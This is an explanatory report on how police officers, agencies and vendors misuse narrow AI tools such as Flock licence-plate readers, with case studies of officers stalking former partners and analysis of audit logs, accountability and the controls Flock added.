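# Misuse of narrow AI systems by the people who run them, and who controls their deployment

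## Narrow AI systems and the people who control them

A narrow AI system is software that does one kind of task, which it has usually learned from examples. Examples include email spam filters, roadside camera systems that read licence plates, and face-matching programs that estimate whether two photographs show the same person. Police forces, welfare agencies, armies, social media companies and research laboratories run such systems, and some of the people in charge have used them for purposes that nobody approved. Police officers, for instance, have searched licence-plate records to follow people they knew. Much of the subject therefore concerns who may use a system, whether anyone else sees that use, and who can stop it.

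TechTarget's *What is narrow AI (weak AI)?* counts every existing AI system as narrow, including chatbots, because it contrasts narrow AI with artificial general intelligence, a theoretical system that could take on any problem. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026), who study policing at the University of Leeds, instead contrast narrow systems with general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, which a user can direct to almost any task by typing a request. Their distinction is more useful for questions of control, because people can write down the purpose of a single-task system and detect when a user departs from it.

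A single purpose also makes a system easier to test. Relins and Birks explain that developers define the task before they build anything, collect examples labelled with the right answer, and train the model to bring its answers closer to the right ones. Anyone with the test data can then compute an error rate and break it down by ethnicity, age or gender. The output is also simple (a score, a match, a category), so an agency can state what the system contributed to a decision and who is responsible for the rest.

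These measurements don't cover the reason for a search. The test set for a face matcher contains pairs of photographs and the right answers, but no information about whether an officer had lawful grounds to search. A matcher that is right 99 times in 100 finds a robbery suspect and the officer's former partner equally well, and making it more accurate helps both searches. A police force can write "only to investigate a recorded crime" into its rules, but the software cannot check whether a search meets that rule. Carmakers have long faced a similar problem. According to an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they must plan for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles, even abuse that the law or the sales contract forbids, because no designer can predict or control everything people will do with a product.

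The boundary between narrow and general AI systems has become less clear, because a tool that only pulls names out of witness statements or summarises incident reports may now run on a general-purpose model. Relins and Birks want safety rules to "follow the model, not the wrapper", because packaging a general-purpose model for a narrow task does not give it the known error rates of a purpose-built one. Their case is strong on accuracy, but the wrapper matters for control because it determines which staff can log in, what they can ask for and what the system records. A caseworker with a claims-sorting tool has the same power over a claimant whichever kind of model does the sorting.

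### Who decides what, from design to use

Suppose a welfare agency wants software that scores benefit claims for the risk of fraud. The *developer*, the people or firm that design and train the software, decides what the score predicts and which past cases the model learns from. If those cases are the ones investigators chose to open, the model partly learns whom investigators used to suspect. A developer acting in bad faith could tamper with the code or the training data, for instance by adding a variable that stands in for nationality or a hidden exemption for certain claims. Few people outside the firm could find such changes.

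The *vendor* sells or hosts the system and is often the firm that built it. It creates the agency's accounts, sends out updates and may keep the claimants' records on its own servers. Its staff could browse those records, pass them to another customer, or change how the model behaves without telling the agency.

The agency is the *deployer*, the organisation that decides what the system is used for. It controls the system mainly by setting the threshold, the score above which it acts on a file. With a threshold of 90 out of 100, an investigator might receive a few dozen files a week, compared with thousands at 60. The agency also chooses whether a high score leads to a second look, a letter or a stopped payment. It could misuse the system by lowering the threshold to meet a savings target while knowing that most of the extra accusations will be false.

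The *operator* is the caseworker who runs the system day to day. Operators can mainly misuse searches and outputs. The caseworker can look up a neighbour's claim or an ex-husband's address, leak a score, or cite the score to justify a decision made for another reason. The last role is the *overseer*, such as an auditor, regulator, court or legislature, which has the authority to examine what the others did. Overseers choose what to inspect and how to respond, and they too can abuse their position, by leaking the records they obtain or withholding their findings.

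Organisations rarely have only one role. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of OpenAI, which both develops and deploys ChatGPT. If OpenAI builds a customer-service chatbot for an insurance company, the insurer becomes the deployer. European law similarly distinguishes "providers" from deployers and gives each its own duties. When one company writes, hosts and runs its own system, as social media platforms do with their feeds, there is no independent customer or supplier to notice a change.

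### Misuse, malfunction and honest error

*Misuse* is use that the operator, deployer or developer knew, or had clear reason to know, was outside the system's lawful or agreed purpose. The definition depends on knowledge rather than harm, so it can include a search that hurts nobody and exclude use that does great damage.

In Arkansas, a malfunctioning algorithm harmed people with disabilities. The state introduced it to set their hours of home care, and many lost hours although their health had not changed since the previous year. According to Hoffmann, the software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and got the calculation wrong for more than 19% of beneficiaries. Neither the agency nor the vendor found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the code.

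In cases of honest error, the fault lies in a person's judgement. A caseworker might mistype a reference number, or accept a score too readily because a machine produced it, which psychologists call automation bias. Hoffmann classes the British English-test affair as honest error. ETS, an international testing organisation, ran voice-recognition software on recordings of a language test that immigrants took for their visas, to catch people who had sent someone else in their place. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid. They did so for more than half of the flagged tests and called all the others questionable. The British government cancelled visas and began deportations based on these results.

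Automation bias is a fair explanation of how a reviewer handles one recording, but it is a weaker excuse for an organisation looking at a flag rate of 97%, which Hoffmann calls an obvious abnormality. Arkansas raises the same difficulty, because the agency went on using the algorithm while complaints kept coming. If an agency has no idea its system is wrong, the problem is a malfunction, but it becomes misuse once the agency confirms the fault and keeps using the system. An agency that has heard complaints but not checked the system is harder to classify, because reasonable people will disagree about how many complaints amount to "clear reason to know".

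Hoffmann treats intention as a spectrum, with negligence and "reckless disregard of easily foreseeable harm" falling between accidental and deliberate harm. Doubtful cases are classed as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. This rule is sensible for a researcher, because outsiders can seldom see how an organisation reached its decisions. However, it also makes organisations look better if they keep poor records of what they knew.

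*Function creep*, the gradual use of a system for purposes other than those it was approved for, is another borderline case. The welfare agency buys its score to pick files for a second look, a year later uses the score to suspend payments, and later still shares it with the tax office. Koops's *The concept of function creep* (2021) defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. On this account, a series of small extensions can turn a system into a different kind of system without anyone having debated the change. It may be impossible to say whether any one step was misuse, since a manager approved each one.

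### Delegated power and the means of checking it

People who delegate the use of a narrow AI system see less of how it is used than those who operate it. A police chief who gives five hundred officers a login cannot monitor everything they do with it. A manager knows less than a caseworker about why the caseworker opened a file, and the legislature that paid for the system may know little beyond its name. Those with the best records also have reasons to keep them private. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that developers can gather comprehensive data on their own systems' failures but have poor incentives to share some of what they find.

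*Access control* is the set of technical or legal rules on who may use a system, for what purpose and with whose approval. A password is a crude form, and a finer one lets only the assigned caseworker open a claimant's file. Access control does much less to stop authorised users with bad motives than to keep strangers out, because those users have already passed the check.

NIST, the US standards institute, defines an *audit log* in its glossary as a chronological record of system activities. To expose misuse by a system's users, the log has to show who used the system, when, on whom and for what stated reason. Users type in the stated reason themselves, so it may be false, and the log deters misuse only if someone reads it.

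*Separation of duties* means arranging work so that the person who uses a power is not the one who checks its use. NIST's catalogue of security controls, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense reproduces in *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, includes a rule that security staff who administer access should not also administer audits. A wrongdoer then needs an accomplice, though two people who agree to cheat can still defeat the arrangement.

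*Accountability* gives the other controls their force. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is merely supplying information. Publishing data is not accountability either, because it does not oblige any particular body to examine the data. The forum need not impose the penalty itself. An ombudsman who can only expose a failure, for example, may prompt a parliament with greater powers to act.

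*Thin oversight* means that nobody outside the deployer regularly sees how its staff use the system or can stop them. Scholars disagree about how much outside checking is practical. The Knight essay draws on work by the regulation scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who found that firms lack independence and that this matters most in monitoring. Other scholars the essay cites reply that leaving risk management to developers and deployers is the only realistic course, because they have the expertise and money that public bodies lack. This reply is stronger for errors than for misuse. A firm's engineers may well be the best people to find a bug, but an agency chief who lowered a threshold to save money is badly placed to investigate that decision.

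### The CSET study and the limits of incident counts

Hoffmann's study tries to identify from past cases how AI systems cause harm. It draws on the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection built largely from press reports, which held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. CSET researchers had already examined over 200 of these incidents closely. For each, they traced a "chain of harm" from the system's deployment to the injury and required a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. Hoffmann drew six recurring mechanisms from that work, then tested the scheme on a random sample of 200 incidents because the earlier cases had not been randomly selected.

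| Mechanism | What happens | Example with a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design (intentional) | The developer builds the system to do harm | Online marketplaces allegedly rigged their search rankings to favour their own products |
| AI misuse (intentional) | A user or operator turns the system to harm against the developer's intentions | Trolls filed mass complaints so that TikTok's moderation software would remove minority creators' posts |
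| Attacks on AI systems (intentional) | An attacker makes the system misbehave or leak data | Researchers showed that Tesla's driver-assistance software could steer a car towards oncoming traffic |
| AI failures (unintentional) | The system errs, degrades or gives biased results | The Arkansas care-hours algorithm |
| Failures of human oversight (unintentional) | People fail to catch or overrule bad output | The English-test voice matching |
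| Integration harm (unintentional) | A working system does damage in its setting | Chicago's gunshot detectors doubled dispatches, and police reached emergency callers more slowly |

The scheme classifies harm as intentional or unintentional, and classifies intentional harm by who meant to cause it: the developer, the user or operator, or an attacker. In the random sample, AI failures were the largest group, with 89 incidents, and most incidents were unintentional. In 48 cases, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built a harmful one. Because many of the cases involve single-purpose systems, Hoffmann concludes that a system's power is a poor predictor of the harm it will do.

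This scheme has no separate category for the people who run a system. A platform owner who rigs its own ranking falls under harm by design, because the owner is also the developer. An agency that ignores warnings probably falls under failed oversight. In both of Hoffmann's examples of misused specialised systems, TikTok's moderation and Google's image search, outsiders gamed the system. The misuse category also covers only malicious harm, so it excludes most function creep.

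Nor can the database show how common misuse is. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three things, which one can write roughly as:

recorded incidents ≈ uses of the system × harms per use × share of harms that reach the database

A rate of misuse is only one of three terms needed to estimate total harm, and outsiders seldom know the other two. Looking at the rate instead of the total can reverse a conclusion. In a worked example on chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that harmful conversations in the United States rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while the conversations in which such harm could occur rose from 4 million to 12 million. Harm per conversation therefore fell by almost half even though total harm increased.

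Only a small and uneven share of incidents reaches a database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters: someone must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and the database must then pick up the report and judge it within scope. If each filter let through half of the incidents reaching it, fewer than 2 in 100 would enter the database. An improper search by an authorised user is likely to go undetected, because the system does not malfunction and the person searched for never learns of it. Mengesha and colleagues find intentional harms especially hard to measure, because attackers don't disclose what they do and nobody reports failed attempts.

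Larger collections do not solve this problem. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged three databases into 9,001 incidents and placed 43% of them under "malicious actors and misuse". Little can be learned about operators and deployers from that figure, because the records for 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents in the category name no organisation that provided or deployed the system. Companies also seldom report incidents themselves. Of 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to companies' US securities filings, the company involved had reported 33.

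Incident records are better evidence of how misuse happens and who is held responsible afterwards. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards et al., 2025) concedes that the AI Incident Database has fallen short of the aviation safety databases it was modelled on, which help engineers prevent crashes, but uses 962 of its incidents to study how people assign responsibility after a failure. Better reporting forms would also help. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) proposes one with separate fields for a system's intended use and its actual use, so that any mismatch would be visible. Often only the deployer, which has the audit log, could fill in the actual use.

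## Police officers who used licence-plate cameras to track people they knew

Automated licence-plate readers (ALPRs) are roadside cameras that photograph passing cars and turn each number plate into text that police can search. American police use them to find stolen cars, suspects and missing people. Some officers have also used them to track their wives, former girlfriends and strangers they wanted to meet. The most prominent supplier is Flock Safety, a private company that put up its first camera in Atlanta in 2017. Flock is the developer and vendor, each police department that leases its cameras is a deployer, and the officer who types in a plate number is an operator.

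### How a search works

A Flock camera is about the size of a shoebox and usually hangs from a pole beside a public road. It runs on solar power and connects through the mobile phone network, so installers can put it almost anywhere. When a car passes, the camera photographs it and image-recognition software reads the plate, even at high speed, at night or in heavy rain. This software is the narrow AI part of the system. Without it, anyone who wanted to follow one car would have to watch the footage from every camera.

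Each reading goes into a database with its place and time. Departments choose whether to share their records with other agencies, including those in other states, so an officer in a small town may be able to search cameras across the country. The officer types a plate number and sees on a map where cameras have recorded the car. An officer who doesn't know the number can search for a description of the vehicle, such as a white minivan with bumper stickers. Officers can also put a plate on a "hot list", and the system then alerts them to the driver's current location whenever a camera captures the car.

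Flock told The Washington Post for its August 2026 investigation, *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool*, that it has more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities. The cameras scan plates 20 billion times a month, or roughly 5,500 times per camera per day. The system has 140,000 active users.

The head of each department decides who gets a login, and anyone with a login can run a search by entering a plate number and a reason. No judge has to approve it. Flock's contracts limit use to "bona fide investigations" of crime, and its training guides tell officers to explain each search in detail, but the software accepts a single word. In Norfolk, Virginia, users entered "cj", "stolen" or "inv" as the reason for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years, according to the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). One officer repeatedly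 typed "la la la la", and nobody noticed. The institute, a civil-liberties law firm, obtained these records in a lawsuit against the city over its cameras.

### The police chief in Braselton, Georgia

Marci Bakely, who lives near Atlanta, met Michael Steffman on a dating app in 2022. Steffman was the police chief of Braselton, a small town about 15 miles from her home. They broke up in late 2023, but he kept texting her about where she had been, sometimes within minutes of her arriving at a shop or a doctor's office. Bakely told The Washington Post that she installed cameras around her house, checked the walls with a hidden-camera detector and had a mechanic check her car for trackers three times. When she pressed Steffman in July 2024, he admitted that he had looked her up on Flock. He called it a lapse in judgement and promised never to look again.

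Bakely believed Steffman until she heard on the local news about Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects police search logs released under public-records laws. According to those logs, he had searched for her plate and her teenage daughter's roughly 600 times. He searched for Bakely's car over about 13 months, sometimes dozens of times in a week, and made many of those searches between midnight and 4 a.m.

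In August 2025 Bakely asked a court for a restraining order. The judge called the chief's conduct "concerning" but refused, because she had no evidence that he was still stalking her. The logs later showed searches continuing until that month, but Bakely had no access to them at the time. At the judge's suggestion she went to the local sheriff's office, which referred the case to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation. Its agents arrested Steffman three months later on charges of stalking, harassment and misuse of a licence-plate reader, and said he had targeted several people. Five days before they announced the arrest, the town had posted a photograph of him with the mayor and council to celebrate his 20 years of service. He died in April 2026, before trial, in what officials said was a suicide. Braselton also fired a second officer over alleged Flock misuse in 2024 and 2025.

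Steffman ran the department that issued the logins and kept the log, and a complaint to the town's police would have gone to him. "Who do you turn the chief of police in to?" Bakely asked. A town manager who read the log once a month would probably have noticed that the chief was looking up the same plate dozens of times a week in the middle of the night.

Other agency heads have used the system in the same way. The sheriff of Jerome County, Idaho, looked up his wife's car hundreds of times. A prosecutor's complaint did not stop him, and over the following weeks he still ran several searches a day. He said he was checking the system's reliability. The police chief of Creve Coeur, Illinois, allegedly tracked his ex-wife while she was seeking an order of protection against him, and told other officers to track her too. He and his deputy chief resigned.

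### Borrowed logins, false reasons and alerts

Steffman searched under his own name, so the log was good evidence once somebody outside his department read it. An officer in Indianapolis faces criminal charges for allegedly using a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. A log records which account ran a search, so anyone who checked these entries would first have suspected the colleague.

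Some officers kept access that their departments should have cut off. An officer in Akron, Ohio, could still search Flock while on leave after fatally shooting a 15-year-old boy, and again later, when he faced sexual assault allegations. The department has since fired him, and he is under criminal investigation for the searches. In Oakland County, Michigan, a deputy allegedly kept using the system after leaving the job. Closing a former employee's account is routine, so the agency that deployed the system bears much of the blame here.

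People without a login can ask someone who has one to run a search. A deputy in Hall County, Georgia, resigned after running ten searches on behalf of a co-worker who had no access to Flock. San Jose police fired an officer for allegedly tracking a domestic-violence victim for her abuser.

*Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system* (Morales, CNN) describes a patrol officer in Shively, Kentucky, who allegedly ran 2,048 searches between January and May 2026 for two cars registered to the mother of his child. He gave a drug investigation as the reason, although she was not a suspect in any. He made 241 of the searches, about 12 a day, between 17 April and 6 May, while she had an order of protection against him. Flock's new automatic audit tool flagged the pattern on a Monday in August, about three months after the searches ended, and police had the officer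 in custody by Tuesday.

Alerts are useful to a stalker who wants to find someone in person. A sheriff's deputy in the Florida Keys met a young actress while providing security at a television shoot. He allegedly put her car on a watch list in Guardian, a rival to Flock, and nearly caused a head-on crash as he sped to pull her over.

Colleagues have sometimes known about the misuse. In Orange City, Florida, an officer sitting near Jarmarus Brown saw a picture of Brown's ex-girlfriend's plate on Brown's screen and told him to stop because he could get into trouble. Brown replied that he knew and was going to stop. According to court records obtained for 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People*, he searched for her plate at least 69 times, her mother's 24 times and her father's 15 times. A friendly warning leaves the officer misusing the system to decide whether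 to stop.

### What happened to the officers

Penalties have ranged from a two-day suspension to six years in prison. The cases below have reached an outcome.

| Officer | Conduct | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy, Riverside County, California | Used Flock in a campaign against his former fiancée; prosecutors said he also followed her and hid a camera in her roommate's bathroom | Convicted on ten charges, including stalking; six years in prison |
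| Officer, Leechburg, Pennsylvania | Tracked his estranged wife; police reported an armed confrontation, and he disputes their description of it | Guilty plea to stalking and official oppression; about 11 months in jail |
| Officer, Orange City, Florida | More than 100 searches for his ex-girlfriend and her parents | No-contest plea; five years' probation and a $618 fine |
| Lieutenant, Kechi, Kansas | Tracked his estranged wife, including to a day-care centre she had hidden from him | Guilty plea to computer crime and stalking; 18 months' probation and loss of police certification |
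| Officer, Niceville, Florida | 192 improper searches, some of them for a fellow officer he had been involved with | Fired; no-contest plea to computer misuse, stalking and battery; probation |
| Sheriff, Jerome County, Idaho | Hundreds of searches for his wife's car | No charges; left office more than two years early |
| Lieutenant, Fort Bend County, Texas | Dozens of searches for several people, one of them in a family dispute with him | Two-day suspension |

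The two men who served time had done much more than run searches. Officers whose offence was mainly looking people up have tended to lose their jobs or receive probation. The law differs by state. Idaho's attorney general, for example, said that misusing a plate reader is not in itself a crime there.

Nearly all officers accused of tracking romantic interests have faced criminal charges and lost their jobs, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026). This probably overstates how often such officers are punished, because the institute finds its cases in press reports and public records, and newspapers are far more likely to report an arrest than a private reprimand.

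### What the counts measure

The Washington Post found that authorities had accused or charged at least 50 officers over unauthorised use of plate readers. Its reporters read thousands of pages of police and court records and interviewed seven alleged victims. In 26 cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officer had spied on a wife, a girlfriend, an ex, an ex's new partner or a woman he wanted to meet. In the others, the authorities had not identified the target, so 26 is a minimum. Forty-six of the 50 cases involved Flock.

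The Institute for Justice's database is much larger, with 279 incidents by October 2026, partly because it covers more kinds of incident. It excludes speed cameras and vehicle-mounted readers, but includes about three dozen cases where a camera misread a plate or an officer misinterpreted the data. More than two dozen other entries involve policy breaches, such as police sharing records with immigration authorities against local rules. That leaves a little over 200 entries, each usually about one person accused of personal or unexplained searches.

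The two counts are not independent, because the Post took some of its cases from the institute's work and both relied heavily on local reporters. The institute also has a stake in the result, because it wants courts to require warrants for these searches. But it links each entry to a source, so readers can check each case.

The list of romantic stalking cases had at least 14 entries when Ingraham, the institute's reporter on the subject, first published it in April 2026. It had 47 by August and about 90 by November. Ingraham launched the institute's wider database on 12 August with more than 100 incidents. A month later it had 227, according to *Police Investigator Accused of Making Over 4,000 Illegal Flock Camera Searches* (Wilkins, 2026).

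Many of the newer entries concern searches made in 2024 and 2025 but discovered only when someone checked the logs, so police misconduct itself probably did not double in a month. In Albany County, New York, a senior investigator allegedly ran more than 4,000 unauthorised searches over two years, about 3,000 of them for her ex-girlfriend's car, before her arrest in September 2026. Wilkins quotes the sheriff calling her "one of my absolute best employees", which suggests that a supervisor's opinion of an officer is a poor guide to that officer's searches.

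Reporters uncovered some of the known cases. Journalists at TCPalm, a Florida news site, noticed odd patterns in a sheriff's office's audit data, and their questions led to the arrest of a deputy who had allegedly searched 300 times for a woman he wanted to date. USA Today's reporters found two cases in Eastpointe, Michigan, and a Washington Post reporter's discovery set off an investigation in Georgetown, Indiana. Departments also began to check their own searches, some with the audit tool that Flock had introduced in April. Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after the tool flagged their searches. DeKalb County, in the same state, suspended eight in August, and Hall County accounts for seven entries in the database in two months. The locations of the known cases therefore depend partly on where someone has checked the logs.

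For the same reason, nobody can calculate a rate of misuse from these figures. Dividing the Post's 46 Flock cases by 140,000 active users gives about one user in 3,000. Using the roughly 200 personal-misuse entries in the institute's October list gives about one in 700. The number of people abusing the system can hardly have quadrupled between the two counts, so most of the difference must come from detection and from what each count includes. The number of users is also a poor denominator because it is a current figure, while the cases go back several years and some involve other companies' cameras.

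An auditor could estimate the rate of misuse by drawing a random sample of searches and asking officers to match each one to a police case, but the records often lack the detail needed. In Joplin, Missouri, the campaign group DeFlock Joplin obtained the department's logs and found that 85% of searches had a one-word reason, such as "suspicious" or "drugs", and that officers had linked fewer than 3% to a criminal case. Most of those searches may well have been legitimate, but an outsider cannot tell.

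### The reply from Flock and its investors

Flock's officials say that officers who misuse the system are a small share of its users. David Ulevitch, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in Flock, told The Washington Post that the 40-odd cases were "an infinitesimally small number" compared with the hundreds of thousands of officers in the country. He called the matter "truly a nonissue" and credited Flock with exposing the officers involved. Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, considers some misuse inevitable and thinks the company's job is to help departments catch it afterwards. In a TED talk in April 2026, he mentioned the Georgia police chief, weighed such cases against the more than one million criminal investigations that Flock says it supported the previous year, and called this "a trade-off that I can make".

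This reply is partly right, because Flock logs every search an officer makes for his ex-wife, whereas parking outside her house leaves no record. Without the logs, the case against Steffman would have rested largely on his texts and Bakely's testimony.

The logs have mostly served to prove misuse that someone already suspected. According to the Institute for Justice, internal investigations were the first to uncover only a few of the dozens of stalking cases it had examined, and most came to light after victims went to the police. Victims can report only what they know about. Bakely suspected that Steffman was watching her because he kept telling her where she had been. If he had said nothing, she would have had no reason to search the logs. The known cases therefore lean towards officers who taunted their targets or searched often enough to attract attention. Prosecutors in Lufkin, Texas,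 have charged an officer who allegedly looked up a former girlfriend and her acquaintances more than 10,000 times, and a deputy in Greenfield, Indiana, is accused of more than 6,000 illegal searches. An officer who looks up an ex three times in a year and says nothing is unlikely to be noticed. However, Hall County caught two investigators who had only two and four known improper searches, so audits can find low-level misuse when a department looks hard enough.

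Ulevitch's comparison treats everyone who has not been caught as innocent, but it would be no safer to assume that they are guilty. Coty Hall, the officer whom Niceville fired, said that "pretty much everybody" in his department used the system improperly. His former chief replied that an audit had found one offender. Hall had a motive to spread the blame and the chief had a motive to contain it, so only an independent review of the logs could settle who was closer to the truth. An internal investigator may be a poor choice for that work. In Milwaukee, a detective assigned to investigate a fellow officer's Flock searches now faces charges of misusing Flock himself.

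Langley's trade-off relies on Flock's own figure of a million investigations, which includes any case the system helped with, even those police would have solved without it. Even if the benefit is as large as he believes, a city can keep it while checking its officers more closely. Some restrictions might slow urgent searches, but having someone read the logs afterwards would not.

### Border officers and older databases

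US border officers were misusing official databases well before most police departments had Flock cameras. Wired obtained internal records from Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the federal border agency, through a freedom-of-information request and published its findings in August 2026. The records cover about 300 alleged incidents between 2009 and 2022. Engadget's *Surprise, surprise* reports that the databases can draw on licence-plate readers, facial recognition and searches of travellers' phones.

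The motives were often the same as in the Flock cases. One officer took contact details from applications to a trusted-traveller scheme, which speeds approved people through border checks, and used them to ask women out. The Daily Beast's *Twisted Border Goons Busted Using Hi-Tech Spy Gear on Exes* describes a woman who obtained her ex-husband's schedule to harass him and an officer who looked up his neighbours. Other allegations were about crime, including that an agent used a database in 2021 to advise smugglers on which routes to take.

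Several of these cases needed no AI, since a name and telephone number on an application form were enough. Plate readers add a record of where people go, including people who have never applied for anything or come to the attention of the police. The CBP figures count allegations in the agency's own files, whereas the Flock counts depend on cases that became public, so they can't be used to tell which workforce behaves worse.

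According to the files, the agency referred 138 of the incidents to managers, assigned 78 to criminal investigators and did not investigate 43. CBP told Wired that it takes allegations seriously and disciplines staff where appropriate, but it handled many of the cases internally or classed them as minor misconduct.

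## Who sets the rules for licence-plate searches

The United States has no federal law on how police may use plate readers. Each department writes its own policy, its town pays for the cameras, and state legislators can add requirements. Flock decides what its software blocks, and judges decide whether officers need a warrant. For most of Flock's history, departments were responsible for supervising their own officers' searches.

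### How Norfolk supervised its officers

Norfolk, Virginia, rents 175 Flock cameras for $2,500 each per year. Two residents sued the city in 2024, and the case showed how little anyone had checked. *Opening Brief of Appellants* (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026), written by two lawyers at the Institute for Justice, sets out the residents' side, drawing on testimony from city officials and police department records.

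The department had no policy on searches when it installed the cameras in 2023. Some months later it issued a temporary order that told patrol officers to stay signed in to Flock for their whole shift and to use it "for law enforcement purposes only". That order stayed in force for almost two years. Flock lets every customer download an audit log, but no Norfolk official looked at one until May 2025, after more than 230,000 searches. By then officers had made many entries of "cj" and "inv", and one had repeatedly entered "protestor identification" without anyone asking why. The department knew of two cases of misuse and had found neither through an audit.

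The reason entered for a licence-plate search is weak evidence of whether the search was legitimate. On 1 July 2025, a driver hit a Norfolk officer while fleeing from police, and officers ran nearly 900 searches for the car. The reasons they entered included "suspicious", "NPD" and "123", according to *Virginia police search vehicle surveillance data 24/7. 'Why?' isn't always clear* (2026), an investigation by WHRO, Norfolk's public broadcaster. The hunt for the driver was legitimate, but these entries don't show that. Someone using the system to stalk a person can enter a plausible reason, such as "drug investigation".

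A case number is better because it points to a record someone else can look up. Norfolk began asking for a case or call number in July 2025, when a new Virginia law required it. But a city official testified that nobody checks whether the numbers are real or match the search, because that "would be entirely too time consuming".

A department can check a sample of searches instead of every one. Norfolk's officers were running nearly 10,000 searches a month. A supervisor who drew 200 of them at random and spent five minutes on each would need about 17 hours a month. If an officer had run 50 improper searches that month, the sample would include at least one of them about two times in three. If the officer had run only three, the chance would be roughly 6%. Sampling therefore works against persistent abusers, provided the supervisor can recognise an improper search, which the case number makes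 possible.

Richmond, the state capital, caught a much smaller breach in a routine review. WTVR's *Richmond police sergeant loses Flock access after policy violation* (2026) reports that a sergeant lost access to the system for sending a Flock image to an FBI agent who was working on a murder case.

### How a town loses control through sharing

A police department may supervise its own officers well and still know little about who else uses its cameras. Flock lets a department share data with agencies in a chosen area or join a national lookup network, whose members can all search one another's records (WHRO, 2025). A town that joins the network therefore lets officers it doesn't know search its camera records, and only their own chiefs supervise them.

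In May 2025, authorities in Texas searched 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion. The search included cameras in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal. According to *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026), Adam King, the sheriff of Johnson County, said the woman's family feared she would bleed to death and officers wanted to get her to a hospital. He denied trying to stop her from leaving the state or having an abortion.

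Nobody in the Washington and Illinois towns decided whether to help with this search. If King's account is right, it was a welfare check of the kind most towns would approve. Otherwise, those towns helped to investigate something their own states permit.

WHRO (2025) found that more than 4,000 agencies across the country had searched Flock licence-plate systems in Virginia, and that about 3,000 of their searches appeared to concern immigration. Local police had promised not to share data for that purpose. According to News From The States, even small towns such as Bridgewater had hundreds of outside agencies searching their data.

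Virginia then banned sharing with agencies outside the state. In a later survey by the state's crime commission, 20 of the 159 agencies that use plate readers said they still allowed it. Each department could have checked its own settings, but the head of the state's police chiefs' association told WHRO that some had been unsure whether Flock had switched off the sharing automatically when the law took effect.

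Flock's answer, announced in August 2026, is an *offence filter*. It lets a town allow outside agencies to search its cameras for stolen cars or violent crimes, for example, but block immigration searches. The filter relies on the searching officer to name the offence truthfully. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, or ACLU (2026), Flock introduced a similar tool in June 2025, meant to block abortion-related searches in states such as Illinois. Officers found that the software would accept "investigation" or even "hehehe" as a reason. Flock then replaced the text box with a menu, which showed officers which reasons would be accepted.

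A filter would not have settled the Texas case even if the officer had been truthful. Flock gives "missing person" as an example of a permitted category, and a sheriff who believed King's account could have chosen it in good faith.

### The controls Flock made compulsory

Flock used to leave most of these questions to its customers. "No one elected me the police chief of America," its chief executive, Garrett Langley, told Forbes in 2025. The company offered a case-number requirement from July 2025 and an automatic audit tool, Audit Assistance, from April 2026, but let departments decide whether to use them. About a quarter of departments had adopted the audit tool when The Washington Post published its investigation in early August.

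On 13 August, Langley (2026) announced in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that both would become compulsory for police customers by the end of the year. He told The Washington Post that he had hoped local lawmakers would impose them first (*Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network*). He also conceded to the BBC that groups such as the ACLU had been right to demand case numbers, a remark quoted in *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group.

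| Control | How it works | Status | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case code | The officer enters a code that ties the search to a case | Optional since July 2025; compulsory by the end of 2026, with an emergency bypass that triggers a review | An officer can borrow the code of an unrelated case |
| Audit Assistance | Software looks for unusual patterns, such as repeated searches for one plate or bursts in the middle of the night, and alerts the department's administrator | Optional since April 2026; compulsory by the end of 2026 | Nobody independent has measured how much misuse it catches |
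| Lockout | The system suspends a user whose searches meet set criteria | Announced in August 2026 | The department's administrator reviews the suspension |
| Seven-day retention | The system deletes plate records after a week instead of 30 days, unless a detective saves them as evidence | Default from August 2026, but existing customers keep their old periods | An officer who searches every day loses little |
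| Offence filter | A department chooses which offences outside agencies may search for | Announced in August 2026 | It relies on the officer to state the offence truthfully |

Shorter retention protects the public at large more than it protects someone whom an officer is already stalking. A single search for a stranger will return a week of that person's movements instead of a month, but an officer who searches for his ex-wife every night can keep his own record of where she has been. Departments can also opt out of the default retention period and keep data for up to a year if an elected official or governing body approves.

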